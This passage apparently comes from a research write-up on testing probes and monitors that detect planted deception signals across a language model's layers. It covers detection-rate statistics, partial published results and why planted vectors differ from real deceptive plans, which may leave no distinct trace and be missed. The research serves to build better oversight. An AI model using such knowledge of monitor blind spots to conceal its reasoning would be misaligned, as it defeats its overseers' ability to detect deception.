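The number of planted cases also limits the table's precision. With 200 cases per cell, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a 3-point difference between two layers could easily be chance. If a monitor detects none of the 200 cases, its true detection rate could still be about 1.5%.

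### Published results that fill part of the table

Several experiments each cover one or a few combinations of planting depth and reading layer. In the injection tests on self-reports, Rubin and colleagues planted signals at two depths and read them at one layer, and Ferrara planted signals at one depth and read them at a few layers above it. Oldfield and colleagues tested one planting depth with a monitor that can use every layer.

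None of these results fills the whole table, because none tests several planting depths at several reading layers. They also report accuracy or AUROC, not detection at a false-positive rate of 1%. Ferrara's test had only 48 examples, too few to measure a rate that low. All three used probes or monitors trained on the planted signals, so they show what a probe or monitor could detect at that depth with such training. A deployed probe has been trained on other examples and may do much worse, so the builder needs results for both kinds of training.

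A planted vector is also cruder than most real problems. It appears suddenly at one layer, while a model's own deceptive plan would develop over many layers and might never produce such a distinct trace. A monitor that detects most planted signals may therefore still miss real deception. Models that researchers have trained to have a particular trait, such as Vo and colleagues' owl models, provide a more natural test. The builder can also control where the trait begins by fine-tuning only the layers above a chosen depth.
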